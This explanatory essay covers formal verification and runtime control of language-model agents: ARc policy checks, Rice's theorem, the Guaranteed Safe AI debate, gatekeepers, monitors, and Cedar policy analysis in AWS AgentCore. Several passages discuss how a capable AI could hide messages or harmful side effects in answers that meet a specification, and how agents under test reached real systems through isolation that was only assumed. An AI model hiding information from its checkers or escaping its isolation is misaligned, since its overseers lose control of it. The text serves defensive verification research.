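An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. They made most of the faulty answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition. The last row of the table gives the results for three language models that judged the answers directly and had to agree.

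| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 |
| ARc, all three agree | 169 | 10 |
| Three language-model judges | 366 | 30 |

They define soundness as 1 minus the fraction of all decisions that were wrong approvals. With three translations in agreement, this is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. A service that approved nothing would score 100%. For someone who has just received an approval, the error rate among approvals is more useful, and it was 10 of 179, or 5.6%. The three judges had a higher rate of 7.6%, but they approved more than twice as many valid answers.

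ARc withheld approval in 1,510 decisions, 89% of the total, and the answer was valid in 962 of them. Some of the 1,510 were definite rejections, but An and colleagues don't report how many were undecided. They argue that a company can have the chatbot revise unapproved answers or pass them to a person, whereas a wrong approval can do real harm. Their argument is reasonable for a bank or an insurer, as long as it has enough staff to handle the answers that revision doesn't resolve.

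Requiring three matching translations removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 correct ones. Repeating the translation doesn't help when all three language models make the same mistake. The translations also share one policy model, M, so a wrong rule in M affects all three. Nobody had reviewed the policy models in this test.

In a smaller study, people spent several hours reviewing the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The number of valid answers that ARc approved rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18. The sample is small, and only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers. In one error, a rule gave a refund to passengers denied boarding, while another denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. The airline meant denied boarding as an exception, but listed it elsewhere in the document. ARc returned "impossible" for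 such a passenger, which led the reviewers to the two rules. They also found that the policy was ambiguous about whether passengers delayed by five hours can get a refund if they travelled anyway, which only the airline could resolve.

### Ways to find a wrong formula

Templates make some errors impossible. CaMeLoT's fixed list of forms, for example, rules out invalid syntax and misplaced operators. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) points out that templates gain this reliability by limiting what people can express. "Approval must come before a refund above $100" fits the form "a must come before b", which produces Before. That form has no place for a running total or for the person who requested the refund, so a translator restricted to it would produce Before even if the shop meant Total.

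Labelled examples can reveal this error. If the shop's owner says that two unapproved refunds of $60 break the rule, Before and Anytime are wrong. The right example can be hard to think of, but when there are several candidate formulas, a program can search for a run on which they differ, such as one that satisfies "Before and not Total". *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that uses such differences to steer several language models towards one formula. If nobody asks the owner, though, the models may settle on a meaning that the shop didn't intend. For the paper's evaluation, the researchers removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies, which illustrates how common unclear rules are.

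Language models can also write the examples. In the workflow of *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), agents can generate tests and prove that the specification fits them. An agent that has misread the documentation may repeat the mistake in the tests, so a user still has to review them.

Another test is for vacuous rules, which are true for a reason unrelated to their purpose. Suppose the shop's software records refunds as negative amounts. Then a > 100 is false for every refund, and Before is true of every run, including one in which the agent refunds $5,000 without approval. To detect this, an engineer can have a model checker test

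EF(refund ∧ a > 100)

which means that some run contains a refund to which the rule applies. If this is false, the rule never has any effect. A more general method is to replace one part of the formula at a time and check whether the result changes. Replacing "approved" with "false" gives G(refund ∧ a > 100 ⇒ false), which forbids all refunds above $100. If every run satisfies even this formula, the approval clause does nothing.

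The model for these tests should include every call the agent could make. A single plan without refunds satisfies the rule legitimately, so testing that plan alone would cause a false alarm. With a complete model, the tests would catch the negative amounts, and the empty list of tool calls in Moon and Varshney's experiment. They would not help to choose between Before, Anytime and Total, since each rules out some runs and allows others.

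A set of rules can also contradict itself. Contradictory rules imply every conclusion, so a checker that only tested whether M and P imply C would approve any answer about a passenger denied boarding. ARc avoids this by first testing whether M contradicts P. It also warns reviewers about contradictory rules and unused variables.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, translate the English into a second formula, and test whether the two formulas are equivalent. A difference reveals a mistake in one of the translation steps. They evaluated this method on Texas's transportation code and parks and wildlife code. But Before would pass this test even if the shop meant Total, because it would become something like "a manager must approve each refund above $100 before the agent pays it", and then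 Before again.

A person who knows the shop could read that sentence and object. Of these methods, only clause-by-clause review compares the formula directly with what the company wants, so it can catch a wrong choice between Before and Total, or the missing amount in the fourth run. ARc shows each rule to reviewers in English that ordinary software builds from fixed phrases, so a language model can't add anything. The main problem is the number of rules. One 274-page document produced 1,467, which would take about 49 hours to read once at two minutes each. Someone reading one rule at a time could also easily miss a conflict between distant rules, which a solver finds more reliably.

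It therefore makes sense to run the automatic tests first and use the reviewers' time for questions about specific runs. For the refund rule, the owner would have to answer three questions to settle where the formulas differ. The answer to a fourth question, about the $500 payment, would show that all three formulas need another condition.

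## A coding agent with a command line, and the limits of specification

A few questions can settle a refund rule because every refund has the same parts: an order, an amount and an approval. A coding agent, which writes and repairs software, usually has a tool with no such parts. The tool passes a line of text to the computer's command line, which can start any program on the machine, including one the agent wrote a minute earlier. A command line is enough to make an agent open-ended, which means having possible actions, effects or surroundings that nobody can fully list in advance.

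### A refund and a command

The table compares the specifications of two tools.

| | Refund order n | Run command c |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | an order number | a line of text |
| Precondition | the customer has paid for order n and has had no refund for it | none that is the same for every c |
| Postcondition | the customer has the money back, and the record shows the refund | the program that c started has ended |
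| Frame condition | no other order or account has changed | none that follows from c |

The middle column covers every order at once. In the last column, whatever holds for every command is close to worthless.

Writing a specification for each command doesn't help much, because the same command can have different effects. Suppose an agent runs `python clean.py`, which deletes some temporary files. The agent then edits clean.py and runs the command again, and this time it deletes the source code. To guarantee that the command deletes only temporary files, a precondition would have to describe the contents of clean.py, every library it loads and anything it downloads while running.

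A list of permitted commands has a similar weakness. A coding agent needs to run tests, and a test runner executes whatever the test files contain. An agent that may both write and run tests can therefore run any program.

What remains is to treat the command as havoc over everything the new process can change. If the process can write anywhere on the disk, no interesting condition about the disk is certain to hold afterwards. But suppose the operating system lets the process write only to a folder called work and blocks its access to the network. With W for "there is a folder called work, with some contents", we then have

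{W} run c {W}

and the frame rule of separation logic extends this to {W ∗ R} run c {W ∗ R}, where R describes every other file. The useful part of the specification therefore comes from the permissions around the tool, and it is the same for every command.

This specification protects the other files, but it allows any contents in the work folder, including the code that the agent was asked to write. If the agent puts a security flaw into a payroll program, the triple is still true, and the harm comes later, when people install the program somewhere else.

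### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no checker can read every program before it runs and correctly work out what it will do. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

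The property "if the program ends, the file ledger.csv is still there" shows why, if we count the final contents of the disk as the program's output.

1. Suppose a checker D always answers correctly whether a program has this property.
2. Take any program P, and write a new program P′ that runs P on a scratch copy of the disk and then deletes ledger.csv.
3. If P ends, P′ goes on to delete the ledger. If P runs forever, P′ never reaches the deletion.
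4. D's answer about P′ therefore reveals whether P ends.

Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so D cannot exist.

The theorem applies only to a checker that always answers, is always right and accepts every program, on a computer with unlimited memory. Each of the methods described so far gives up at least one of these:

- Dafny may fail to find a proof, and a gate can then refuse the action.
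- Soteria's planner writes in a restricted language without loops, so every plan ends if its tools do.
- Hoare proved the correctness of one particular program for division.
- SPIN and nuXmv searched finite models.

Real computers have finite memory, so they have a finite number of states, but there are too many to search exhaustively. One gigabyte holds 8,589,934,592 bits, so it has 2 to the power of 8,589,934,592 possible states. A search therefore needs a model much smaller than the machine itself.

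The permissions around the work folder avoid the theorem in another way. If the operating system refuses every request to delete ledger.csv, all programs, including P′, leave the file in place. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a property that all programs share.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a different theorem, under which no fixed formal system can certify all safe behavior once that behavior's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds a certain threshold. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The paper recommends attaching a proof to each decision, so that the checker would not have to search for one. But a checker that accepts only proofs from its own fixed axioms is still a fixed formal system, so some safe decisions would have no acceptable proof.

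Both theorems allow a gate that never passes an unsafe action, but they imply that such a gate will sometimes refuse a safe program or give no answer if it has to handle unrestricted programs. For most users, this limitation matters less than the time checking takes.

### How the search grows

A model of the agent's surroundings with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as "the tests pass" and "the new version is live", has 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 possible states, because each fact doubles the number. A checker that handled a million states a second would need about 18 minutes to check them all, or about 36,500 years if the model had 60 facts.

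The number of possible action sequences grows in the same way. An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 10 steps has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, about 10 trillion, even if no tool takes arguments. With 100 steps, there are 20¹⁰⁰ sequences, a number with 131 digits.

A model checker doesn't have to follow every sequence separately, because different sequences can lead to the same state. If the rules depend only on which tools the agent has already called, the checker can track the history with 20 flags, one for each tool. At most 616,666 combinations of those flags can arise within ten calls, compared with 10 trillion sequences. But this reduction disappears if a rule depends on the full order of the calls, or if each call can leave the files in a different condition, as is normal with a command line.

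Symbolic search, which nuXmv uses, goes further by handling many states with one formula. With 30 facts, the formula "approved" describes all 536,870,912 states in which that fact is true, and the checker can work out the effect of an action on all of them at once. However, the size of the formulas is hard to predict. They may stay small throughout the search or become too large for the computer's memory. In decision diagrams, a standard format for these formulas, the diagram for "z is the product of x and y" grows exponentially with the number of binary digits.

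An engineer can also limit the search to runs of at most k steps. With 20 tools and a bound of five, there are 3.2 million five-step sequences. Any violation the search finds is a real run of the model, but the search ignores everything after step k. If an agent may delete at most five files, every violation takes at least six steps, so a five-step search would find nothing wrong with an agent that had no limit on deletions. A bounded search is conclusive if every reachable state is within k steps of the start, as it was for the two overlapping transfers when k was 4. It is also conclusive if the framework stops the agent after k steps, but then the agent can't do longer jobs.

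Decomposition splits the model into parts. Two parts with 15 facts each have 2 × 32,768 = 65,536 states between them, instead of more than a billion. Somebody then has to write down what each part assumes about the other and prove that the other part makes it true. For a coding agent, one part might be the code repository and the other the system that installs new versions, and the assumption might be that the installation system accepts only code that has passed its tests. If the agent can also use its command line to change the installation system, the parts are no longer separate and the proof for each one may fail, as it did for two transfers from the same account.

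Several agents working together make the problem even harder. Dantas and colleagues point out that the time needed to check the usual temporal formulas grows moderately with the size of the model for one agent, but for several agents every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can determine in general what a group of agents could bring about together when each remembers everything it has observed but can't see the others' internal states. Both multi-agent studies in their survey avoided this by modelling the whole group as a single machine.

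Checking is fast when people have fixed an agent's possible paths in advance. AgentProof, described by Dantas and colleagues, takes less than a second to check a workflow diagram with up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, and 55% broke a rule requiring human approval for certain steps. But if a node gives a language model a command line, checking the diagram covers only the order of the nodes, not what happens inside that node.

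### What the survey of 38 studies found

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies, none of which had model-checked plans on the scale of long coding tasks. Their example of such tasks is SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in code repositories. The verified systems in the survey handled plans of 5 to 30 actions rather than hundreds.

How much this shows depends on how the reviewers searched. Between 20 and 29 May 2026, they searched six databases for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying or enforcing what language-model agents do. One reviewer screened 71 records, read 47 papers in full and kept 38. In September, they repeated the search, and three reviewers screened the 37 records it returned. The three agreed well with each other, and all of them accepted 11 records that were not among the original 38. Ten of those already existed in May, so the first round had missed them.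 All three reviewers also agreed that three of the original 38 did not belong.

"None of the 38" is therefore a weaker claim than "nobody". The sample doesn't include Soteria, CaMeLoT or the PocketFlow proof either. But CaMeLoT and Soteria don't contradict the finding, because the safe plan in CaMeLoT's test had eight calls and Soteria's typical airline plan had eight states.

The survey also rates the evidence for nine of the field's main claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine that runs from High to Very Low. It rates two claims Moderate, that none of 16 language-model agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models write temporal formulas with correct syntax more than 90% of the time. The other seven, each based on one or two studies in narrow settings, are rated Very Low, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures.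 GRADE starts observational studies at Low, but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, and they tell stricter readers to move each rating down a level.

These ratings apply to measured figures, such as the share of violations a monitor prevents, not to the validity of proofs. A machine-checked proof of a weak rule is still valid, and a benchmark score for the same system may still be misleading.

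Some properties of the software around an agent can be proved before the agent runs, even if it makes up its plan as it goes. Moon and Varshney proved that PocketFlow's rules hold for every action the model might choose, and the proof for the work folder covers every command. Dantas and colleagues conclude that checking before execution is "structurally inapplicable" to agents that plan as they go. This is true of checking the plan, since there is no plan to check, but it is too strong as a statement about agents in general.

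### When the surroundings differ from the model

If an assumption about the environment is false, for example because an effect bypasses PocketFlow's interface, the proof is still valid but no longer gives any reason to expect the rule to hold. In 2026, developers reported that agents under test had reached real systems because the testers had wrongly assumed that the agents were isolated from them.

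A false assumption about isolation does more damage than a mistake in one rule. If a shop's refund formula leaves out the approved amount, its rules about addresses and passwords still work, but if the agent isn't isolated, every proof that assumed it was can't be relied on. More careful proofs about the agent don't fix this. Someone has to test the isolation itself, and test it again whenever the settings change.

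Engineers build the barrier around a coding agent themselves, so they can list the folders and network connections its process is supposed to reach and compare the list with the machine. Nobody has such a list for customers, weather or living cells. If an agent's actions matter because of their effects on things like these, a proof about those actions needs a model of a world that people did not design.

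### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Nora Ammann, David Dalrymple, Steve Omohundro and others, argues that people should build such models. Testers can try only some inputs, in environments they have thought of, so tests can't put a firm limit on the risk from a system that acts in new situations. People don't accept aircraft or nuclear power stations without such a limit. The paper argues that, above a certain level of risk, AI developers should likewise have to show that a system is safe, instead of waiting for others to show that it isn't.

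Omohundro puts the argument most strongly in a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. He argues that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness. He concludes that any approach that works against such systems must use formal proof.

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description that can answer what would happen in the world if the AI produced a given output.
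- The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- The verifier proves that, according to the world model, an output meets the specification, or that the probability of breaking it stays below a stated limit.

The AI must submit each proposed action, with a proof, to a gatekeeper instead of acting on the world directly. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which is much easier than finding it. The setup again consists of a transition system, a formula and a checker, but the transition system now includes the relevant part of the physical world.

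Proponents answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that the model needn't be exact. Suppose an AI manages the cooling of a computer room and wants to switch off one of two pumps. Nobody knows exactly how much heat each pump removes, but it is always between 40 and 45 kilowatts, and the computers produce between 20 and 38. The room cannot heat up with one pump running, because even the lowest removal rate, 40, exceeds the highest production rate, 38. This proof covers every combination of values within those ranges. Like the simplified Java programs in the Remote Agent work, the model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more.

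A model may also contain probabilities. Let 𝓜 be a set of possible models of the world, and let a be the proposed action. The verifier has to prove

Pr(harm after a, according to M) ≤ ε, for every M in 𝓜

If the real world behaves like any one of these models, the real probability of harm is also at most ε, even if the engineers don't know which model it matches.

Critics have criticized the proposal for promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe answered one of them by pointing out that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. Ammann distinguishes proofs by strength. Some show that an event never happens, some put a firm upper limit on its probability, and some show only that an estimate would approach the right answer with enough computing time.

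Another objection is that trustworthy guarantees may be possible only for short periods. Ammann calls the achievable length an open question, and describes an arrangement in which short guarantees are enough. It relies on a simple, trusted backup controller. For the computer room, this might just switch both pumps on. A state is recoverable if the backup can keep the room cool from there. Before each step, the verifier tries to prove that the AI's next move leads only to recoverable states. If it can't, the backup takes over. "The room is in a recoverable state" is then an invariant, so the room stays safe indefinitely even though each proof covers only the next step or two.

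For a coding agent, a backup controller works only to the extent that people can undo what the agent has done. If the system copies every file before each command, and the agent can't reach the copies, people can recover the files it deletes. They can't undo sending a password to a stranger, so no backup controller can make that safe.

A capable AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that meets the specification. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof, showing that no other answer is correct. The AI can then give only that answer or none, which conveys at most one bit of information. This works for sorting a list of different numbers, but not for writing a program, since many programs would be correct. If 1,024 of them would pass, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Ammann would therefore also accept a limit on the number of bits, but a program of ordinary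 length has vastly more than 1,024 acceptable versions.

Ammann says the approach suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open. Ammann argues that even narrow uses would matter a great deal. Engineers have already proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct. If they could do the same for the software behind power and water supplies, criminals and rogue AI systems would have fewer ways to attack.

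### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

The best-known criticism came five months after the position paper, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a software engineer who likes formal methods. He says he maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use to search for inputs that break a property they state. He is probably also the unsigned commenter under Ammann's reply who took part in the workshop where the proposal began.

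His first objection concerns the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine what it does. Even a small language model has a few billion, far more than verification tools can handle. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would be easier, but it would not apply to the network as it runs, because computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1.

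Ammann and Omohundro largely agree with this objection. Researchers can prove limits on the outputs of small networks, but Omohundro doubts that this will be practical for large language models. The objection is a good one against any plan to verify a language model from the inside, but it doesn't affect their proposal, because the gatekeeper checks the network's output, however the network computed it. The proofs based on havoc don't depend on how the network computes its output either.

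The second objection is more serious. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels, with a gap between each and the next: the properties people care about, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can connect the specification with the implementation, but someone still has to show that the world model matches a reality that is partly unknown. In his words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

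A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, and the engineers are 99% sure that their set of models includes one that matches the real world. In the remaining 1% of cases, the proof gives no limit. The overall probability of harm could then be as high as

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Improving the proof to one in a billion would change almost nothing. Reducing the doubt about the model from 1% to 0.1% would make the limit ten times lower.

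Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least has them written down for others to examine. The proposal also adds a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model. In the computer room, someone might install new machines that bring the heat to 50 kilowatts. The proof about the single pump would no longer apply, but the monitor would measure more than 38 kilowatts, and the backup controller would switch on the second pump. The monitor helps only if the sensor measures the quantity that has changed and there is still time to recover.

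The unsigned comment, probably by Hatfield-Dodds, supports the monitor but adds that planning for one "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That goes too far, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and a monitor tests part of that condition. But the word "guaranteed" does suggest something stronger than this conditional claim.

His example of the gap comes from an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Omohundro. He says they want machines that manufacture DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans, which he considers far beyond current biology. Omohundro replies that they meant something simpler: a safety board would keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would have to prove that it makes nothing else. This proof is possible because a program can check whether a sequence is on the list. The board decides whether the sequence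 is harmless, which a program can't check, just as a refund rule leaves the hard question to a manager.

Ammann defends a more ambitious version that screens the sequences with a deliberately cautious biological model, and concedes that the model would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The two proponents disagree here about how much of the world to put into the model.

The third objection concerns proposals to use AI only as a tool that produces verified software. Hatfield-Dodds supports making such software, but he thinks ordinary programs will not match machine learning at what it does best. He also thinks a tool soon becomes an agent, because anyone can run it in a loop, asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro replies that this is why the surrounding infrastructure needs gatekeepers. Neither of them shows who would make everyone use a gatekeeper.

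### Which disagreements better tools could settle

Some of the dispute concerns how much work the proofs take. Ammann replied to the critics less than a year after the position paper. In the year before that reply, automated provers had gone from solving 26% of miniF2F, a set of mathematical problems in formal notation, to solving 63%. Later results have weakened the critics' doubts about the work involved. In DafnyPro, which Dantas and colleagues include in their survey, a language model writes the annotations that Dafny needs for a proof. DafnyPro produced correct proofs for 86% of a benchmark, 16 percentage points more than the previous best. Language models also wrote most of the PocketFlow proof.

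The unsigned comment in the earlier exchange calls the whole proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. PocketFlow provides one for the gatekeeper, but its proof stops at the framework's interface and includes no substantial world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly lists AI-written code, the software around a model and containment measures as things that people might verify, but says that current methods could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave.

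Whether people can write good world models fast enough depends partly on their tools. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft the models and look for surprising consequences, while people check the result. Others want to learn the models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes agents that build a predictive model and a simpler model for verification at the same time, and correct both as they go. The paper is a statement of aims, but it cites work in which researchers measured the abstraction error, which is how far a simpler model's predictions differ from those of the system it represents.

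ProbGuard, another system in the survey, is a modest working example. It uses records of earlier runs to learn a transition system with a probability on every step, which it then uses to predict violations. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. In simulated driving, it gave warnings up to 16 seconds ahead without false alarms. But the probabilities come from past runs in the same setting, so they may be wrong after the setting changes, and an open-ended agent can change it.

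Even with faster provers and better drafting, a useful model may not exist. It is easy to make a model sound by allowing every behavior, but if the other cars on a road may do anything at any moment, every trip can end in a crash and no route is provably safe. To prove something useful, the model has to exclude some behavior, and someone has to know that the excluded behavior never occurs. Physics and a few measurements may be enough to establish that for a pump. The unsigned comment calls the claim that such models are feasible for people "risible", and a different commenter asks Ammann how one could soundly approximate human psychology. A third suggests assuming that people are safe from any manipulation shorter than some number of bits, but admits that nobody knows the number.

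More computing power doesn't close the gap between the specification and the properties people care about. Ammann proposes to specify only which states a system must stay out of, which is easier than specifying everything people want. That works if people can describe the bad states in terms the model contains, such as temperatures. A requirement that a payroll program treat everyone fairly can't be described that way until somebody decides what "fairly" means.

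Neither kind of progress would directly answer a complaint about scope. According to the unsigned comment, supporters cite closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees about current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad protection. Another commenter asks what share of economically valuable work would qualify, but nobody in the discussion gives an estimate.

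A single job for a coding agent can include some requirements that engineers can specify formally and others that they can't. If the agent repairs a payroll program inside the work folder, engineers can prove that it changes no other file. They can also state as a postcondition that every net salary equals gross salary minus tax, and use Dafny to try to prove it. But the agent then writes a summary for the person who decides whether to install the new version. Whether that summary will mislead her depends on what she already knows and how closely she reads, and nobody has a model of that.

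## Which checks can be done before deployment

A refund agent is easier to check than a coding agent because it doesn't need a command line. Suppose a shop gives its agent three tools for looking up an order, asking a manager to approve a refund, and paying the refund. The shop has also settled what its rule means: once the refunds on an order total more than $100, a manager who did not request the refund must approve the exact amount. Engineers can check five parts of this system before release.

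| Part | What they check | Method | Evidence | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool contracts | The refund tool does what its contract promises. | Generated tests, or a proof if the source code is available | The calls tried and any failures | A new version of the tool, its database or the payment provider's software |
| Permission rules | The rules allow the refunds the shop wants and no others. | Logical analysis of the rules | A proof covering every request, or a request that breaks the claim | A change to a rule or to a tool's parameters |
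| Framework code | No call reaches the refund tool without passing the rules. | Deductive proof, plus attempts to get round the framework | The proof and its trusted assumptions | A new version of the framework, a new tool or new network settings |
| Reusable plans | Every route through a standard procedure obeys the rules. | Deductive proof | One proof for each plan | A change to the plan, a rule or a tool contract |
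| Approval workflow | No order of events leads to an unapproved payment. | Model checking | A completed search, or a counterexample | A new step, a new role or a new way to retry |

A plan's proof assumes that the tools meet their contracts, so if the shop changes the refund tool's contract, the engineers have to repeat the plan proofs as well as the tool tests.

### Testing the refund tool against its contract

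If the refund tool pays twice when the network is slow, a plan that calls it once can refund the customer twice even though the plan's proof is valid. Someone therefore has to compare the real tool with its contract.

For a refund of a cents on an order, the precondition is that a is more than 0 and at most the price paid minus earlier refunds. The postcondition is that the order's refund total has risen by a, and the frame condition is that no other record has changed. In a property-based test, a programmer writes down such conditions and a library generates the inputs. This one uses Hypothesis, the tool that Hatfield-Dodds maintains:

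```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(paid=st.integers(1, 100_000),
       amounts=st.lists(st.integers(-100, 100_000), max_size=10))
def test_refunds(paid, amounts):
    shop = make_test_shop()         # test database with other orders
    order = shop.add_order(paid)    # all amounts in cents
    others = shop.records_except(order)
    refunded = 0
    for a in amounts:
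        allowed = 0 < a <= paid - refunded
        accepted = shop.refund(order, a)
        assert accepted == allowed
        if allowed:
            refunded += a
        assert shop.total_refunded(order) == refunded
        assert shop.records_except(order) == others
```

Each run creates an order with a random price and requests up to ten refunds on it. After every call, the test checks that the tool accepted or refused correctly, that the total is right, and that the other records are unchanged. A Hoare triple would allow the tool to do anything when the precondition is false, but the test requires a refusal because an agent will sometimes ask for too much.

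A thousand runs make up to 10,000 refund calls, which is useful evidence but no proof. Suppose the tool goes wrong for a single amount out of 100,000. If the library picked amounts evenly, 10,000 calls would miss the fault with probability

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

A million calls would miss it with a probability of about 0.00005. But no number of calls would reveal a fault that appears only in conditions the test never creates. This test makes one call at a time, so it can't find the error in which two overlapping payments both pass the same check. Its database also never loses a connection. The shop also needs tests that send two refunds at once and tests that repeat a request after its reply is lost.

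The way random inputs are generated also affects how quickly tests find bugs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of Cedar, Amazon's language for permission rules. When the developers generated rules, data and requests independently, the parts rarely fitted together, so the tests mostly exercised the error-handling code. Generating a description of the data first, and then rules and requests to match it, found bugs faster. The refund test has a similar weakness because, after a few successful refunds, little of the price is left and most random amounts are too large. A better generator would often pick the exact remainder or one cent more.

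If the shop wrote the tool, engineers may be able to prove the code correct, which would cover every amount. They can't do that for the payment provider's software, so they should repeat the tests regularly on the provider's test system. After release, the agent's software can check the postcondition of every live call, but only after the money has moved.

### Analysing permission rules with Cedar

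Cedar is the best-documented industrial example of checking such rules before release. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, present it as a language in which each policy permits or forbids certain actions by certain users on certain resources. The engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. A policy for small refunds might look like this:

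```
permit (principal, action == Action::"PayRefund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 10000 };
```

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Cedar policies to control agents' tool calls in its AgentCore service. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the general release to 3 March 2026. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code, and checks every call it receives against the policies.

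Much of the analysis happens before the agent calls any tool. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a language model can draft policies from plain English. Ordinary software first checks that the policies refer to real tools and parameters, then looks for policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, a second analysis examines the whole set. In one example, a policy permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but the second blocks every refund the first was meant to allow.

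The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, the old policy allows a bulk discount on at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions. The new one makes the exception apply only if the order also has more than 200 items. With q for the quantity and L for "the order includes limited editions", the two conditions are

old: q ≥ 50 and not L

new: q ≥ 50 and not (L and q > 200)

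The software translates both policies into formulas and uses an automatic solver to look for a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies. Any order for between 50 and 200 limited-edition items qualifies, such as an order for 73. There is no request that the old policy allows and the new one denies, so the new policy is more permissive, although its extra condition makes it look stricter.

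This is closer to Hoare logic than to model checking. The condition in a "permit" policy acts as a precondition on the call, and comparing two policies means checking whether one condition implies the other. The comparison involves no transition system or sequence of actions. Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. To enforce the $100 limit on an order's total refunds, the shop's software would have to supply the earlier refunds as data with each request.

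### What is proved about Cedar itself

Cedar's developers modeled the language in Lean, the proof checker that Koomullil used for certificates. Disselkoen and colleagues list seven properties they proved about the model, including that a "forbid" policy always overrides "permit" policies, that the engine denies a request if no policy permits it, that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, and that evaluation always ends.

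The production engine is a separate program, written by hand in Rust, and nobody has proved that it matches the Lean model. Instead, the developers run both on millions of generated inputs every day and compare the results. Work on the model and its proofs exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more. Ten of those 21 were found by comparing the Rust code with the model, and the rest by testing properties of the Rust code directly.

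For the solver-based analysis, Cutler and colleagues had proved their translation into formulas only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives Lean proofs for five analyses, including whether a policy set denies everything and whether two sets are equivalent. The proofs show that the analyses neither miss a violation nor report a false one if the solver is correct. The general machinery took 158 hours to model and 505 hours to prove, after which the five analyses took one working day. A demonstration tool found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, and each query typically took less than a tenth of a second. The production service is again a Rust version, which the developers test daily against the Lean one.

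AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* slightly overstates the guarantee when it claims that the proof of the translation ensures that the results exactly match how policies behave in production. The last link, from the Lean model to the Rust engine, depends on testing. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which proposes a narrower language with machine-checked C code, says that both approaches only move trust elsewhere. For a shop, the remaining risk is probably much smaller than the risk of writing the wrong refund rule.

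### Rules that allow too little or too much

A rule set that denies every refund would satisfy any list of forbidden refunds. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks Cedar policies against both a "floor", which describes requests the policy must allow, and a "ceiling", which describes the most it may allow. For the shop, a floor might contain every refund of up to $100 on an order with no earlier refunds and enough money left to return.

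A reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves the meaning of each requirement separately. Software then assembles the floors and ceilings, and a language model writes a policy to fit them. The policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

These checks can't correct a mistake in the vocabulary. In the researchers' example, members of a band are allowed to download its new album. If the data records only that someone is a "band member", the policy lets members of every band download the album, and no later check reveals the error. The shop would have the same problem if its data recorded that someone is a manager but not which branch she manages.

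### Framework, plans and approvals

To show that every refund call passes the rules, engineers can prove the framework code correct for any output of the language model, as Moon and Varshney did for PocketFlow. Engineers also need to test the assumption that no refund can bypass the gateway, because a gateway such as AWS's controls only the traffic that goes through it. A tester can log in to the agent's machine and try to pay a refund without using the gateway. The attempt should fail because only the gateway holds the password for the payment system.

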